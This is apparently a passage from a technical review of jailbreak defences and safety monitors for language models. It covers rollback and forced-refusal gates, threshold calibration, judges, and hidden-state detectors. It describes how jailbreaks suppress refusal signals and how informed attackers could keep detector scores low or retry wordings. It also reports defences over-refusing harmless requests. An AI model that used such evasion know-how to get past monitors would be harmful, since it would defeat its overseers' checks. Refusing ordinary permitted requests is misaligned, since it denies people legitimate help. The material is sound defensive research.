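At $\alpha = 1$ only the difference between the models remains, so a sensible token to which both give a high probability loses its advantage over nonsense. On Qwen2.5-7B with prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, the share of harmful responses fell from 12.28 to 6.55 per cent as $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, but the text became nearly useless. The table shows the results when CARE applied different interventions only after a rollback. The quality score is the percentage of comparisons in which a judge preferred the answer to one from GPT-4o, and the last column is the average number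 of tokens a user had to wait for.

| Intervention | Harmful responses (%) | Quality | Wait (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding on every token | 6.55 | 0.01 | – |
| Rollback, then a new ordinary sample | 10.06 | 58.34 | 66.15 |
| Rollback, then contrastive decoding | 4.57 | 49.63 | 57.71 |
| Rollback, then only the apologetic opening | 6.09 | 55.24 | 54.24 |
| Rollback, then introspection | 4.53 | 55.95 | 57.06 |

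Contrastive decoding became workable only with the gate. Rolling back alone reduced harmful responses by about two percentage points, because a new ordinary sample often leads to the same kind of text. Inserting the apologetic opening reduced them much more, which fits the earlier finding that even a base model tends to continue a refusal once someone has started it.

All these harm rates come from one classifier. If CARE's guard uses a similar model, the comparison may make the method look better than it is, because CARE keeps rewriting the text until the guard accepts it. Another judge or human readers would give a better estimate.

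CARE also makes every user wait for the first 40 tokens, and for another 40 after each rollback. Lengthening the buffer improves safety more than adding attempts does. When Hu and colleagues increased the number of attempts with a short buffer, harmful responses levelled off at about 4.5 per cent. With a single attempt and a longer buffer, they fell to about 1 per cent, with an average wait of about 120 tokens. A longer buffer lets the program go back to a point before the answer started to turn harmful, whereas repeated attempts with a short buffer restart from the same compromised text. Answer quality declined gradually in both cases.

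Running the guard throughout an answer can also take a lot of computation. A lighter version rolls back only once, then applies the intervention to the rest of the answer without further checks. The user can see the replacement text as the model writes it, so the average wait fell to about 40 tokens. With contrastive decoding at full strength, harmful responses fell from 4.57 to 3.54 per cent, but the quality score also fell, from 49.63 to 45.41.

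### Forcing the opening of a refusal

A program can write a refusal token directly instead of raising its probability. *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, 2026) does this for prompts that fail a test based on the words "Sure" and "Sorry".

The test uses gradients, so the method needs the model's parameters as well as its logits. For a given prompt, a word's gradient gives the direction in which each parameter would have to change to make that word a more likely answer. Prompts that affect the model in similar ways produce gradients that point in similar directions.

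Before use, the program computes gradients for ten harmful and ten harmless reference prompts. It keeps the groups of parameters, called slices, in which the harmful prompts resemble one another much more than they resemble the harmless ones. For a new prompt $x$ and a word $r$, the score is the average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way, over the set $S$ of selected slices:

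$$\text{score}_r(x) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \cos\!\big(g_s(x, r),\; g_s^{\text{harmful}}(r)\big)$$

Here $g_s(x,r)$ is the new prompt's gradient in slice $s$, and $g_s^{\text{harmful}}(r)$ is the average for the harmful references. The gate opens only if both scores pass their thresholds:

$$\text{score}_{\text{Sure}}(x) > t_{\text{Sure}} \quad \text{and} \quad \text{score}_{\text{Sorry}}(x) > t_{\text{Sorry}}$$

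The program then starts the answer with one or two refusal tokens, or a phrase such as "Sorry, I can't", and lets the model continue.

The method extends GradSafe, a detector from 2024 that uses only "Sure". The table compares the two methods' results in per cent. AdvBench contains no harmless prompts.

| Test set | Harmful flagged, GradSafe | Harmful flagged, both words | Harmless flagged, GradSafe | Harmless flagged, both words |
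|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 66.39 | 72.67 | 1.55 | 2.54 |
| XSTest | 95.00 | 91.00 | 7.11 | 3.33 |
| AdvBench | 99.23 | 99.80 | – | – |

Chiniya and colleagues claim that their method reduces false positives by 52 per cent at comparable recall (the true positive rate). This is roughly true on XSTest, although the method also missed nearly twice as many harmful prompts there. On ToxicChat, false positives rose by more than half. Adding a second condition cannot by itself flag more prompts, so a lower threshold for "Sure" probably explains both this rise and the additional harmful prompts that the method caught. The paper's attack success rates count every harmful prompt that the detector missed, whether or not it led to a harmful answer.

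The method has higher false positive rates on the newer models in the paper. It wrongly flagged between 12.4 and 15.2 per cent of harmless ToxicChat prompts on three Qwen3 models, which is too many for most services. On Llama-2-7B, the questions it refused included how to whittle a knife, how to get scissors and how to ask a roommate to move out without hurting their feelings. Chiniya and colleagues suggest adding similar harmless questions to the reference prompts.

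Their intervention guarantees only the first few tokens of a refusal, though they describe the result as a guaranteed refusal. The model writes everything after those tokens and can still comply, as models sometimes did under SafeDecoding. Inserting a longer phrase probably helps, since the base models that Qi and colleagues tested continued refusing more reliably after "I apologize, but I cannot" than after "I apologize".

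The defence reportedly adds 13 to 18 milliseconds to the time before the first token, which is 80 to 101 milliseconds without it. This increase is surprisingly small, because computing a gradient normally takes longer than computing the logits, and the method needs two gradients for every prompt. The method also needs more memory. An operator should measure the added delay and memory use on the hardware that will run the model.

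### Choosing what the gate does

The right action depends first on how often the trigger is wrong. A boost tolerates some errors when the model samples its tokens, because a harmless request that sets off the trigger can still get a normal answer. This advantage disappears with greedy decoding. A boost is also the only one of these actions whose strength an operator can adjust in small steps. It works best at the start of an answer, where safety training has had the most influence on the probabilities. Later in the answer, it must be combined with something like SSD's small model, which has learned to refuse after a harmful opening.

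Restarting suits a service that samples at a high temperature and whose model refuses well enough under greedy decoding. It is the safest choice for ordinary users, since a false alarm only makes their responses less varied. It needs a second defence against jailbreaks, which can work alongside it. For example, a gated boost could act on requests that pass the greedy probe but have a high refusal mass.

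Rolling back makes sense when the harm is in one part of a long answer and the rest is worth keeping. It requires a trigger that still works hundreds of tokens into the text, which the refusal mass may not do. The disclaimer test in SafeProbing is more promising because it becomes informative when harmful material appears. The buffer should be longer than the usual delay between the start of a harmful passage and its detection, or the user will already have seen part of the passage.

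Halting is the simplest action, but it affects harmless users the most because they lose the whole answer. For example, Park and colleagues' simple halt rule stopped nearly half of the harmless prompts that were formatted like an attack. Halting is therefore best reserved for triggers with very few false alarms, or for subjects where giving a single harmful answer would be much worse than losing many harmless ones. In those cases, a fixed refusal message is safer than a forced opening because the model can't continue after it.

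## Setting thresholds and testing the defence

The right threshold for a gate depends on both the detector and the share of requests that are harmful. On most services nearly all requests are harmless, so even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Hu and colleagues consider a false positive rate of 5 per cent unacceptable for this reason and suspect that companies would tolerate far less.

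### How many alarms are right

If $\pi$ is the share of requests that are harmful, the share of alarms that are right, called the precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Take a service that receives one million requests, of which 0.5 per cent are harmful. That share is invented, but the detection rates in the table are the ones MULI achieved on ToxicChat. The service then has 5,000 harmful requests and 995,000 harmless ones.

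| False positive rate | True positive rate | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 42.54% | 2,127 | 995 | 68% |
| 1% | 81.22% | 4,061 | 9,950 | 29% |
| 10% | 98.34% | 4,917 | 99,500 | 5% |

Going from the first row to the second catches 1,934 more harmful requests and adds 8,955 false alarms, or between four and five for each extra catch. Going from the second to the third adds about 105 false alarms for each extra catch. An operator can choose a threshold by deciding how many harmless users it is willing to disturb to stop one more harmful request. That number depends on how serious the harm is and on what the gate does.

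The share of alarms that are correct depends as much on how many requests are harmful as on the detector. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, 96 per cent of alarms would be correct if 5 per cent of requests were harmful, but only 18 per cent if 0.05 per cent were. Benchmarks usually contain a far higher proportion of harmful prompts than real traffic does. About 7 per cent of the ToxicChat test prompts are toxic, so at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, 86 per cent of MULI's alarms on that benchmark are correct, compared with 29 per cent in the example.

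The F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate, has the same problem. Chiniya and colleagues chose the thresholds for their gradient-based detector by maximising F1. In XSTest, one of their test sets, 200 of the 450 prompts are harmful, and a threshold that maximises F1 on such a mixture will usually be too loose for a service where one request in 200 is harmful. They are also inconsistent about which data they used to set the thresholds. In one place they name the 20 reference prompts, but the curves they use to explain the choice come from ToxicChat and XSTest. If they tuned the thresholds on those sets, their results there are too optimistic.

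To estimate the harmful share, an operator can label a random sample of all requests. Labelling only the flagged ones would leave out the harmful requests the detector misses. The sample has to be large, because finding ten harmful requests among 2,000 gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.92 per cent for the true share.

Measuring low false positive rates takes even more data. MULI's rate of 0.1 per cent on ToxicChat corresponds to about five false alarms, so the true rate could plausibly be between 0.03 and 0.25 per cent. In the example, that range means about 340 to 2,460 false alarms. Hu and colleagues also report that MULI caught 24.03 per cent of toxic prompts at a false positive rate of 0.01 per cent, but on this test set that rate corresponds to less than one false alarm.

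An operator therefore needs tens of thousands of harmless requests to set a threshold at this level. These can come from real traffic. Nearly all of it is harmless, so reviewers only have to read the highest-scoring requests to find out which would be false alarms.

### When a detector checks every token

A detector that checks each new token has many chances to make a mistake about the same answer. Suppose each check on a harmless answer has a 0.01 per cent chance of raising a false alarm. If the checks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in an answer of 500 tokens would be

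$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{500} \approx 0.049$$

or about 4.9 per cent. If every answer in the example had 500 tokens, about 48,500 harmless users would be affected.

The false alarm rate per check is a poor measure of how many users lose an answer, because real checks are correlated. After 200 tokens, the next check covers the same text plus one more token, so the score usually changes little and false alarms come in runs. With a false alarm rate of 0.01 per cent per check, a harmless answer of 500 tokens has 0.05 false alarms on average. If these come in runs of 20, about 0.25 per cent of answers have a false alarm. In the extreme case where the detector flags an answer at every check or at none, only 0.01 per cent do.

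The threshold has to be set per response instead. The operator runs the detector on harmless answers and records the highest danger score in each:

$$m = \max_t s_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the score at step $t$. With 20,000 harmless answers and a permitted false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the operator sets the threshold between the 20th and 21st highest values of $m$. This accounts for the correlation without modelling it. When low scores signal danger, as with the loss in SafeProbing, the operator records the lowest value instead.

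The answers must be as long as those on the real service, because a longer answer gives the detector more chances to make a mistake. The detector should also check the same steps that it will check in use. Requiring two flagged steps in a row would almost eliminate false alarms if steps were independent, but it helps much less when flagged steps come in runs of 20.

### Judging the answers

Measuring the attack success rate requires a judge, and the choice of judge can change the measured rate more than the defence does. The simplest is a keyword judge, which only checks for refusal phrases.

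A keyword judge, which searches responses for refusal phrases, gives a high score to any defence that inserts those phrases. Chiniya and colleagues' method forces openings such as "Sorry, I can't", and the paper's list of refusal phrases includes those words. Every flagged prompt therefore counts as a refusal, whatever the model writes next. Models sometimes apologise and then comply, so the test doesn't show whether the defence worked. The same problem applies to methods that raise the probability of refusal tokens.

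Keyword judges also miss the softer refusals that become common at high temperatures. Howard and colleagues sampled 10,190 answers from Qwen2.5-7B at each of three temperatures, in response to harmful prompts that the model refuses under greedy decoding. The table shows the percentage of answers that their panel of three classifiers labelled as refusals, and the percentage that were refusals containing a stock phrase.

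| Temperature | Refusals according to the panel | Refusals with a stock phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 95.6 | 72.5 |
| 1.5 | 93.9 | 61.7 |
| 2.0 | 92.5 | 47.3 |

The model's refusal rate appears to fall by 25 percentage points as the temperature rises if refusals are counted only by the stock phrases. The panel's figures show a fall of about three points, so most of the missing refusals were still refusals, worded differently.

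Some attacks make keywords useless. Park and colleagues tried to separate successful from failed jailbreaks by counting words from their refusal and compliance lists in the finished answers. On DeepInception attacks, this did no better than guessing (AUC 0.500), because the answers often avoid the standard refusal words.

Safety classifiers, models trained to label harmful text, avoid these problems but often disagree with one another. Park and colleagues had two of them and GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, judge the same 720 answers. The last column of the table uses the 132 hand-checked answers that were not ambiguous.

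| Judge | Attack success rate (%) | Same label as Llama Guard (%) | Matches with human labels (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 39.6 | – | 102 |
| HarmBench classifier | 33.3 | 84.3 | 88 |
| GPT-4o | 42.9 | 87.8 | 103 |

That column makes the judges look worse than they are on typical answers, because the hand-checked sample favoured disputed ones. Even so, the attack success rate for the same answers varies by almost ten percentage points depending on the judge. A smaller difference between two papers that used different judges may therefore have nothing to do with their defences. The two human raters also initially disagreed on whether 47 of 240 answers were safe, ambiguous or harmful.

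Howard and colleagues compared their panel's majority vote with the majority label of three human readers on 50 answers, and the two agreed on 45. In all five disagreements, the panel labelled the answer a refusal and the human majority did not. Errors in this direction make a model look safer on harmful prompts and more cautious on harmless ones. WildGuard, one of the panel's three classifiers, agreed with the human majority on 48 answers. The sample is too small to conclude that WildGuard is better than the panel, but a majority vote does not remove errors that the classifiers share.

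In a good test, the judge assesses both whether the model refused and whether the answer is harmful. An answer can be both a refusal and harmful, or neither, as when the model produces gibberish. Howard and colleagues' automatic check classed 99.97 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's answers as gibberish at a temperature of 2 with the model's default sampling settings. A keyword judge would have counted nearly all of these as successful attacks. The researchers changed the sampling method for this model and counted incoherent answers separately.

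Tests that sample answers should also be run several times. For Llama-3.1-8B on JailbreakBench at a temperature of 2, the share of refusals that remained refusals under sampling had a standard deviation of 6.1 percentage points across runs. With a single run, a real difference of that size could easily be missed, or one could appear by chance.

### Test sets

A defence can fail in several ways, and no single set of prompts reveals all of them. The table lists the prompt sets an operator needs and the results that would indicate a failure.

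| Test set | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Plain harmful prompts | The model answers requests that it refused without the defence |
| Jailbreaks not used in tuning | Detection is high for the attacks used in tuning and low for the others |
| Harmless prompts with alarming words | The model refuses many more of them, while the attack success rate looks excellent |
| Harmless prompts in the format of an attack | Their scores are about as high as those of harmful prompts in the same format |
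| Ordinary tasks | Scores for maths, coding or writing fall, even if refusals do not rise |

Models often refuse plain harmful prompts without a defence, so these prompts are a poor test of whether a defence helps. In Chiniya and colleagues' tests on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, the undefended models refused 99.5 per cent under greedy decoding and the defence caught 99.8 per cent, a difference of one or two prompts. Every method they compared also had a precision of 100 per cent, because AdvBench contains no harmless prompts to flag by mistake. Such a set is still useful for checking that a defence has not weakened existing refusals.

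For jailbreaks, the operator should leave whole families of attack out of the tuning data and use them for testing. New prompts from a family used in tuning make the test too easy, as Candogan and colleagues' transfer experiments showed.

XSTest is the usual set of harmless prompts with alarming words. It has 250 of these and 200 harmful counterparts, so a detector can be tested on requests that differ by only a few words. GradSafe flagged "How do I whittle a knife?" but not a version in which the user wants to kill his sister with the knife. Chiniya and colleagues' method flagged both. OR-Bench has a larger collection of such harmless requests. Neither set resembles ordinary traffic, so both are better for finding mistakes than for choosing a threshold. XSTest is also too small to measure false-alarm rates finely, since one false alarm is 0.4 per cent of its harmless prompts.

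SafeDecoding's results on ToxicChat show why such a test should accompany the attack success rate. In Chiniya and colleagues' comparison, SafeDecoding had by far the lowest attack success rate, 7.38 per cent, but it also refused 62.89 per cent of the harmless prompts. Only about one in ten of the prompts it refused was harmful. The exact figures should be treated with some caution, because in the same comparison SafeDecoding wrongly refused 45.11 per cent of harmless prompts on XSTest, while undefended greedy decoding refused 57.56 per cent. A defence that encourages refusal is unlikely to reduce over-refusal, so the keyword judge or the averaging over different models may have distorted the result.

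Testing a detector on harmless prompts written in the format of an attack shows whether it responds to the request or only to the format. Park and colleagues' simple halt rule stopped nearly half of these prompts. Such false alarms matter more for some formats than others, because many honest users ask for fiction or role play but hardly any add a machine-optimised string to a question.

Ordinary tasks should come from the service itself where possible. A coding assistant, for example, needs a test with code.

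### Attackers who know the defence

Existing jailbreaks only test a defence against attackers who do not know about it, because their designers had no reason to lower the danger score. An attacker who knows about the defence has to get a harmful answer while keeping the score below the threshold. The defence is strong if these goals conflict, so that any prompt that makes the model comply also raises the score. Testing this requires attacks designed to achieve both goals. Such tests are especially important for detectors based on token probabilities, because anyone with a copy of an open model can compute the score.

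Chen and colleagues ran such tests and their detector failed, while Candogan and colleagues' detector held up in theirs. The papers on MULI, SafeProbing, refusal-gated decoding, refusal tokens and Park and colleagues' halt rule report no such test. Chiniya and colleagues list adaptive attacks as a possible weakness, yet elsewhere they describe their results on AdvBench, a fixed list of requests written before their defence existed, as robust "even under adaptive adversarial conditions".

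A failed attack is good evidence that a defence works only if the tester shows that the same kind of attack succeeds without the defence, then gives it more time with the defence on. Candogan and colleagues did both. The tester should also vary how much access the attacker has to the model. Chen and colleagues' detector still performed well when they prepared the attack on a different model, so a company that keeps its model's parameters private may be safer than the worst result suggests.

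Attackers can also try again. A first-token detector gives an unchanged prompt essentially the same score every time, but a new wording gets a new score. If the detector caught each wording independently with a probability of 81.22 per cent, the chance that at least one of ten wordings got past it would be

$$1 - 0.8122^{10} \approx 0.88$$

Different wordings of one request tend to get similar scores, which lowers this figure. The model may also still refuse a request that the detector misses. An operator can measure the real risk by testing several wordings of each harmful request and counting how many requests succeed at least once.

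### Calibrating and recalibrating

An operator can calibrate a detector in seven steps:

1. Fix everything that affects the score, including the model version, its quantization, the prompt template, the token list and the temperature used for scoring.
2. Estimate the harmful share from a random sample of traffic, and decide how many false alarms the service can tolerate. This gives the permitted false positive rate.
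3. Run the complete detector on tens of thousands of real requests and record one score per response. Review the highest-scoring ones by hand, remove those that are harmful, and set the threshold so that only the permitted share of harmless responses exceeds it.
4. Measure the true positive rate at that threshold on harmful prompts that played no part in building the detector. If it is too low, change the detector instead of loosening the threshold.
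5. Run the five test sets with and without the defence, using the same judges both times, and have people check a sample of the labels.
6. Test the defence against an informed attacker.
7. Let the detector log its alarms on live traffic without acting on them, and compare their number with the prediction before switching the gate on.

Step 4 does not always produce a usable threshold. One version of Howard and colleagues' method uses a classifier to identify refusals that the phrase list misses. They required at least 98 per cent of these additional detections to be correct, but no threshold achieved this on Llama-3.1-8B, so they turned the classifier off for that model.

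Thresholds also do not carry over between models. In the same method, a second threshold determines when the program can skip the refusal check. Howard and colleagues used the same rule to set it for all seven models, and the values ranged from 0.03 to 0.21.

The operator should repeat the whole procedure for a new model, starting with the token list, because the model may refuse in different words. A change in quantization usually shifts the logits but not the wording of refusals, so the operator should repeat the procedure from step 3. Repeating it matters most at strict thresholds, where MULI lost more than half of its detections on a compressed Llama-2-7B. A new prompt template or system prompt changes the text just before the first token of the answer. This can shift every score and change how refusals begin, so the operator should check the token list before setting a new threshold.

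Rerunning a fixed set of harmless requests can reveal unannounced changes to the system. With 10,000 requests and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, about ten should exceed the threshold. If 30 do after a software update, the threshold no longer gives the intended false positive rate. The number of alarms on live traffic can also change because users behave differently. The example service should see about 3,120 alarms per million requests at the strictest threshold in the table. If that number doubles while the result on the fixed set stays the same, reviewers need to read a sample of the new alarms to see whether harmful requests have become more common or harmless users have started asking about something new.

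## What internal activations show that token probabilities miss

Each layer of a language model updates every token's hidden state, but the model computes the logits only from the last layer's hidden states. A detector that reads token probabilities therefore uses only the model's final output, while one that reads hidden states can use any layer and any token. This extra access is useful if hidden states can indicate that a request is harmful without the model becoming much more likely to refuse it.

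### What the logits leave out

Let $h$ be the last layer's hidden state after a final rescaling step. Each vocabulary entry $v$ has a fixed vector $u_v$, and its logit is the dot product $z_v = u_v \cdot h$. The compliance-refusal margin is then

$$S = (\bar{u}_{\mathcal{C}} - \bar{u}_{\mathcal{R}}) \cdot h$$

where $\bar{u}_{\mathcal{C}}$ and $\bar{u}_{\mathcal{R}}$ are the average vectors of the compliance and refusal tokens. The margin measures $h$ along one direction, although $h$ usually has thousands of dimensions. Two prompts can differ greatly in all the others and still get the same margin.

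The full set of logits loses much less information. A vocabulary has far more entries than $h$ has dimensions, so the logits normally determine $h$ completely. MULI, which gives every token a learned weight, is therefore close to a linear classifier on the last hidden state. This may be why it detected some toxic prompts even with GPT-2, which had never learned to refuse. But the logits at one position leave out earlier layers and earlier tokens, where information about harm may be easier to find.

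### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared hidden states in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the fixed text that a chat program adds after the request to mark the start of the model's turn. The model has seen the whole request at both points.

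Without the added text, refusal rates on harmful AdvBench requests fell from 100 to 85.3 per cent for Llama-2, from 96.0 to 58.9 per cent for Llama-3 and from 98.0 to 81.3 per cent for Qwen2.

The team then averaged the hidden states of harmful requests that a model refused and, separately, those of harmless requests that it answered. They checked which average was closer to the hidden states of the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it answered and harmless requests it refused. At the end of the request, the harmful requests it answered mostly resembled other harmful requests, and the harmless requests it refused resembled other harmless ones. At the end of the added text, the mistakes instead resembled requests that got the same response. First-token probabilities come from this later point, so they reflect whether the model will refuse more than whether it has detected harm.

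Zhao, Huang and colleagues tested whether these patterns affect behaviour. They took the difference between the two averages at each point to get a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, then added each direction to the hidden states of harmless requests, a technique called steering. On Llama-3, the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94 per cent of these requests and the refusal direction up to 100 per cent. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect on the other two models. The two directions have little in common, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 on Llama-2.

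Steering along either direction can cause refusals, so the team needed a task in which the two would lead to opposite answers. After each request, they added a question asking whether it could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answers "No" for a harmless request. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed many of these answers to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left them at "No".

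This is good evidence that the directions do different things, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged. If that direction pushes the model towards negative words, the answer would stay "No" even if the judgement had changed.

Jailbreaks differ in which internal signals they suppress. Machine-optimised strings and jailbreak templates generally lowered the refusal signal but sometimes left the harmfulness signal high. Persuasive prompts sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal as well.

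### Using the harmfulness signal as a detector

Latent Guard, the detector that Zhao, Huang and colleagues built from this signal, compares the hidden state at the end of the request with the average harmful and harmless states, $\mu_{\text{harmful}}$ and $\mu_{\text{harmless}}$, at each of the model's $L$ layers:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h^{\ell}, \mu^{\ell}_{\text{harmful}}\big) - \cos\big(h^{\ell}, \mu^{\ell}_{\text{harmless}}\big)\Big]$$

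The method flags the request if $\Delta$ is positive. The averages come from only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. The table compares the method's accuracy, in percent, with that of Llama Guard 3 on requests the model had handled wrongly. The first four rows cover harmful requests the model answered.

| Requests | Llama-3: Llama Guard 3 | Llama-3: Latent Guard | Qwen2: Llama Guard 3 | Qwen2: Latent Guard |
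|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-optimised string | 99.2 | 91.0 | 97.8 | 100.0 |
| Persuasion | 6.8 | 65.0 | 17.8 | 75.0 |
| Jailbreak template | 50.0 | 100.0 | 91.4 | 53.5 |
| Plain harmful request | 37.3 | 59.3 | 59.4 | 54.6 |
| Harmless but refused | 50.0 | 78.5 | 50.0 | 91.6 |

Latent Guard does much better on persuasion and on harmless requests that the model refused. A detector based on the model's tendency to refuse would probably flag most of those harmless requests. However, Latent Guard recognised only 54.6 and 59.3 per cent of the plain harmful requests that Qwen2 and Llama-3, respectively, had answered. In the remaining cases, the model apparently neither refused the request nor represented it as harmful, at least as this score measures it.

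The harmfulness signal can also persist after an attack removes refusal. In one experiment, fine-tuning a model on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers led it to answer new harmful requests, but hardly changed their harmfulness scores. The experiment covers only this narrow kind of fine-tuning.

### Recognising harm across languages

A model may refuse a harmful request in English but answer its translation. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) investigated whether the model fails to recognise the harm or recognises it but answers anyway. They tested Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and major Indian languages, on 100 harmful prompts and their harmless counterparts in six languages.

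For each language, a direction in the model's activations separates harmful from harmless prompts. Around the middle of the network, these directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 between Indian languages and 0.90 between English and Indian languages. The model therefore represents harm in much the same way in all six languages, though more strongly in English.

The change in hidden states when the model refused was nearly at right angles to the harm direction in every layer. It was largest near the output, growing sixfold from layer 11 to layer 18, the last layer.

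Kompella and Mahajan then added the harm direction at layer 10 and tracked the log-probability of refusal tokens through the later layers. Compared with the run without the change, it was 1.70 higher at layer 10, 0.62 higher at layer 14, and 1.31 lower at the output. A detector that used output probabilities would have missed the added harm signal. But Sarvam-30B writes out its reasoning before it answers, so refusal tokens were probably very unlikely at that point anyway.

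Adding the same direction at every step of the answer did produce refusals. The model then refused 65 per cent of the harmful prompts it had previously answered and 4 per cent of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size produced refusals for about 13 per cent of the harmful prompts. Recognition of harm can therefore lead to refusal in this model, but the effect builds up as the model writes.

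Their explanation for the difference between languages involves the model's experts, which are small sub-networks. Only a few of them process each token. The experts most closely associated with harm overlap considerably between English and the Indian languages in the middle layers, but hardly at all in the last layer. The overlap fell in the same way in a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. That model does not reason before answering, so they could not use it to confirm the findings about how refusal builds up during the answer.

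### A danger signal that does not stop the answer

Models that skip some layers to save computation offer another way to separate recognition from refusal. In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) studied FlexiDepth, a version of Llama-3-8B that chooses which of its later layers to run for each token. On WildJailbreak, FlexiDepth gave harmful answers to 41.67 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 8.33 per cent for the original model.

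Linear classifiers trained on the hidden state of the last prompt token at each layer separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.946 by layer 16 of 32. Yet of 200 harmful prompts, 62 had a positive danger score at layer 20 and still led to a harmful answer.

That count almost certainly describes the layer-skipping model. If the original Llama-3 answered prompts like these at its WildJailbreak rate, it would give only about 17 harmful answers in total. The result shows that a readable danger signal does not guarantee a refusal, but the rate of 62 in 200 should not be applied to ordinary models.

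In rare cases, skipping a single later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer. In one example, the model refused to write a fake news report when it ran layer 21 but wrote the report when it skipped that layer. This kind of reversal occurred in six combinations of prompt and layer, while 170 other refusals stayed refusals.

Li and Harris used these findings to train SafeDepth, which learns to run the layers that help the model respond safely. It lowered the harmful answer rate on WildJailbreak from FlexiDepth's 41.67 to 30.21 per cent and false refusals on XSTest from 12.0 to 4.0 per cent. The original model, which runs all its layers, still gave far fewer harmful answers than SafeDepth.

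An operator can't tell from this how many of the 62 prompts a logit detector would have missed, because refusal tokens can still have a raised probability when the model complies.

### Monitoring hidden states during the answer

*TrajGuard* follows the hidden states of the answer as the model writes it. Before use, it estimates the average and spread of hidden states for 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions in eight selected layers. For each new token, it computes

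$$r = d_{\text{harmless}}(h) - d_{\text{harmful}}(h)$$

where $d$ is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes the spread of each group into account. A positive value means that the state is closer to the harmful group. TrajGuard smooths the scores over recent tokens and, if the result stays above a threshold for three steps in a row, pauses the answer. The same language model then judges whether the request and the text so far are unsafe.

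It starts from the premise that disguised prompts often look harmless in the model's activations, and that the harm becomes visible only as the model generates its answer. This seems to conflict with the strong harmfulness signal that Zhao, Huang and colleagues found at the end of some jailbroken requests. The type of jailbreak probably explains part of the difference, since persuasion jailbreaks also weakened the signal they found.

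The table gives the average attack success rate over twelve jailbreaks, in per cent. Qwen3Guard is a separate safety classifier that screened the prompts.

| Model | No defence | Qwen3Guard | TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52 | 7 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57 | 8 | 4 |
| Mistral-7B | 75 | 9 | 10 |
| Vicuna-7B | 75 | 8 | 5 |

This corresponds to an average defence success rate of about 95 per cent. The advantage over Qwen3Guard is small, but TrajGuard interferes less with harmless requests. Vicuna's false positive rate on XSTest was 37 per cent without either defence. TrajGuard added 1.5 percentage points to it, and Qwen3Guard added 12.4.

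This result depends on the judgement step, without which the additional false positive rate rose to 18.4 per cent. The step also accounts for nearly all of the added delay, since monitoring alone took 0.8 milliseconds per answer and the full method took 189.9. TrajGuard uses the hidden states mainly to decide when to run this slower check. For most attacks the check came after 18 to 33 tokens, but for DeepInception it came after about 86, so a service that displays text as it is generated would already have shown part of the answer.

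### Training a small monitor

A trained monitor can learn which parts of the hidden states matter instead of comparing them with two averages. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from the Sing Team at Ant Group, describes a monitor that combines hidden states from three layers and produces ten scores at every token. Eight of these classify the request as safe or as one of seven kinds of risk, one rates the safety of the answer so far, and one estimates whether the answer contains made-up information.

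Training data usually have one label per answer, but an unsafe answer can begin with harmless text. Treating every token as unsafe would teach the monitor to raise false alarms. SingProbe therefore gives more weight in training to the tokens that it already considers risky. If $p_t$ is the predicted risk at token $t$, the weight is

$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{\beta p_t/T}}{\sum_s e^{\beta p_s/T}}$$

Here $T$ controls how strongly the weights concentrate on risky tokens. The factor $\beta$ starts near zero, when the predictions are still too similar to be useful, and grows as they become more distinct. The harmless introduction to an unsafe answer then gets little weight, while in a safe answer the tokens most likely to cause a false alarm get the most.

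With the base model Ling-3.0-flash, SingProbe averaged an F1 score of 0.873 for classifying answers, compared with 0.860 for the best separate guard. For classifying requests, it scored 0.867, slightly below the best separate guard's 0.871. The request score is averaged over an answer of up to 512 tokens, so this result does not show how well SingProbe would screen a request before the answer begins.

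SingProbe's advantage was larger for locating harm within an answer. Its average AUC over individual tokens was 0.948, against 0.899 for the best separate guard that checks text as the model writes it. The Sing Team also trained a plain version of the monitor, with equal weight on every token. That version's AUC was 0.923, so about half of SingProbe's lead comes from the training method.

SingProbe added less than 0.5 per cent to serving time in the team's implementation. On five sets of ordinary requests, such as maths and coding tasks, it wrongly flagged 0.01 per cent of answers. These sets contain few sensitive questions, so they are a weak test of over-refusal.

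### Predicting a refusal before the first token

Hidden states can also save computation. In refusal-gated decoding, the model first generates a few tokens greedily, and the program checks whether they match a list of known refusal openings. The hidden-state variant by Howard and colleagues estimates the probability of refusal from the hidden state at the last prompt token. Like MULI, it learns a weighted sum from labelled examples and turns it into a probability, but it weights hidden-state values instead of token log-odds. If the probability is very low, the program skips the greedy check and samples an answer immediately. If it is very high, the program returns the greedy answer, even if its opening isn't on the list. Otherwise, the program runs the usual check.

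The team set the low threshold so that at most 0.5 per cent of the refusals in the calibration data would skip the check. This cut the added delay from 2.2–4.3 per cent to at most 0.5 per cent, and the method still separated refusals from other answers about as well as before.

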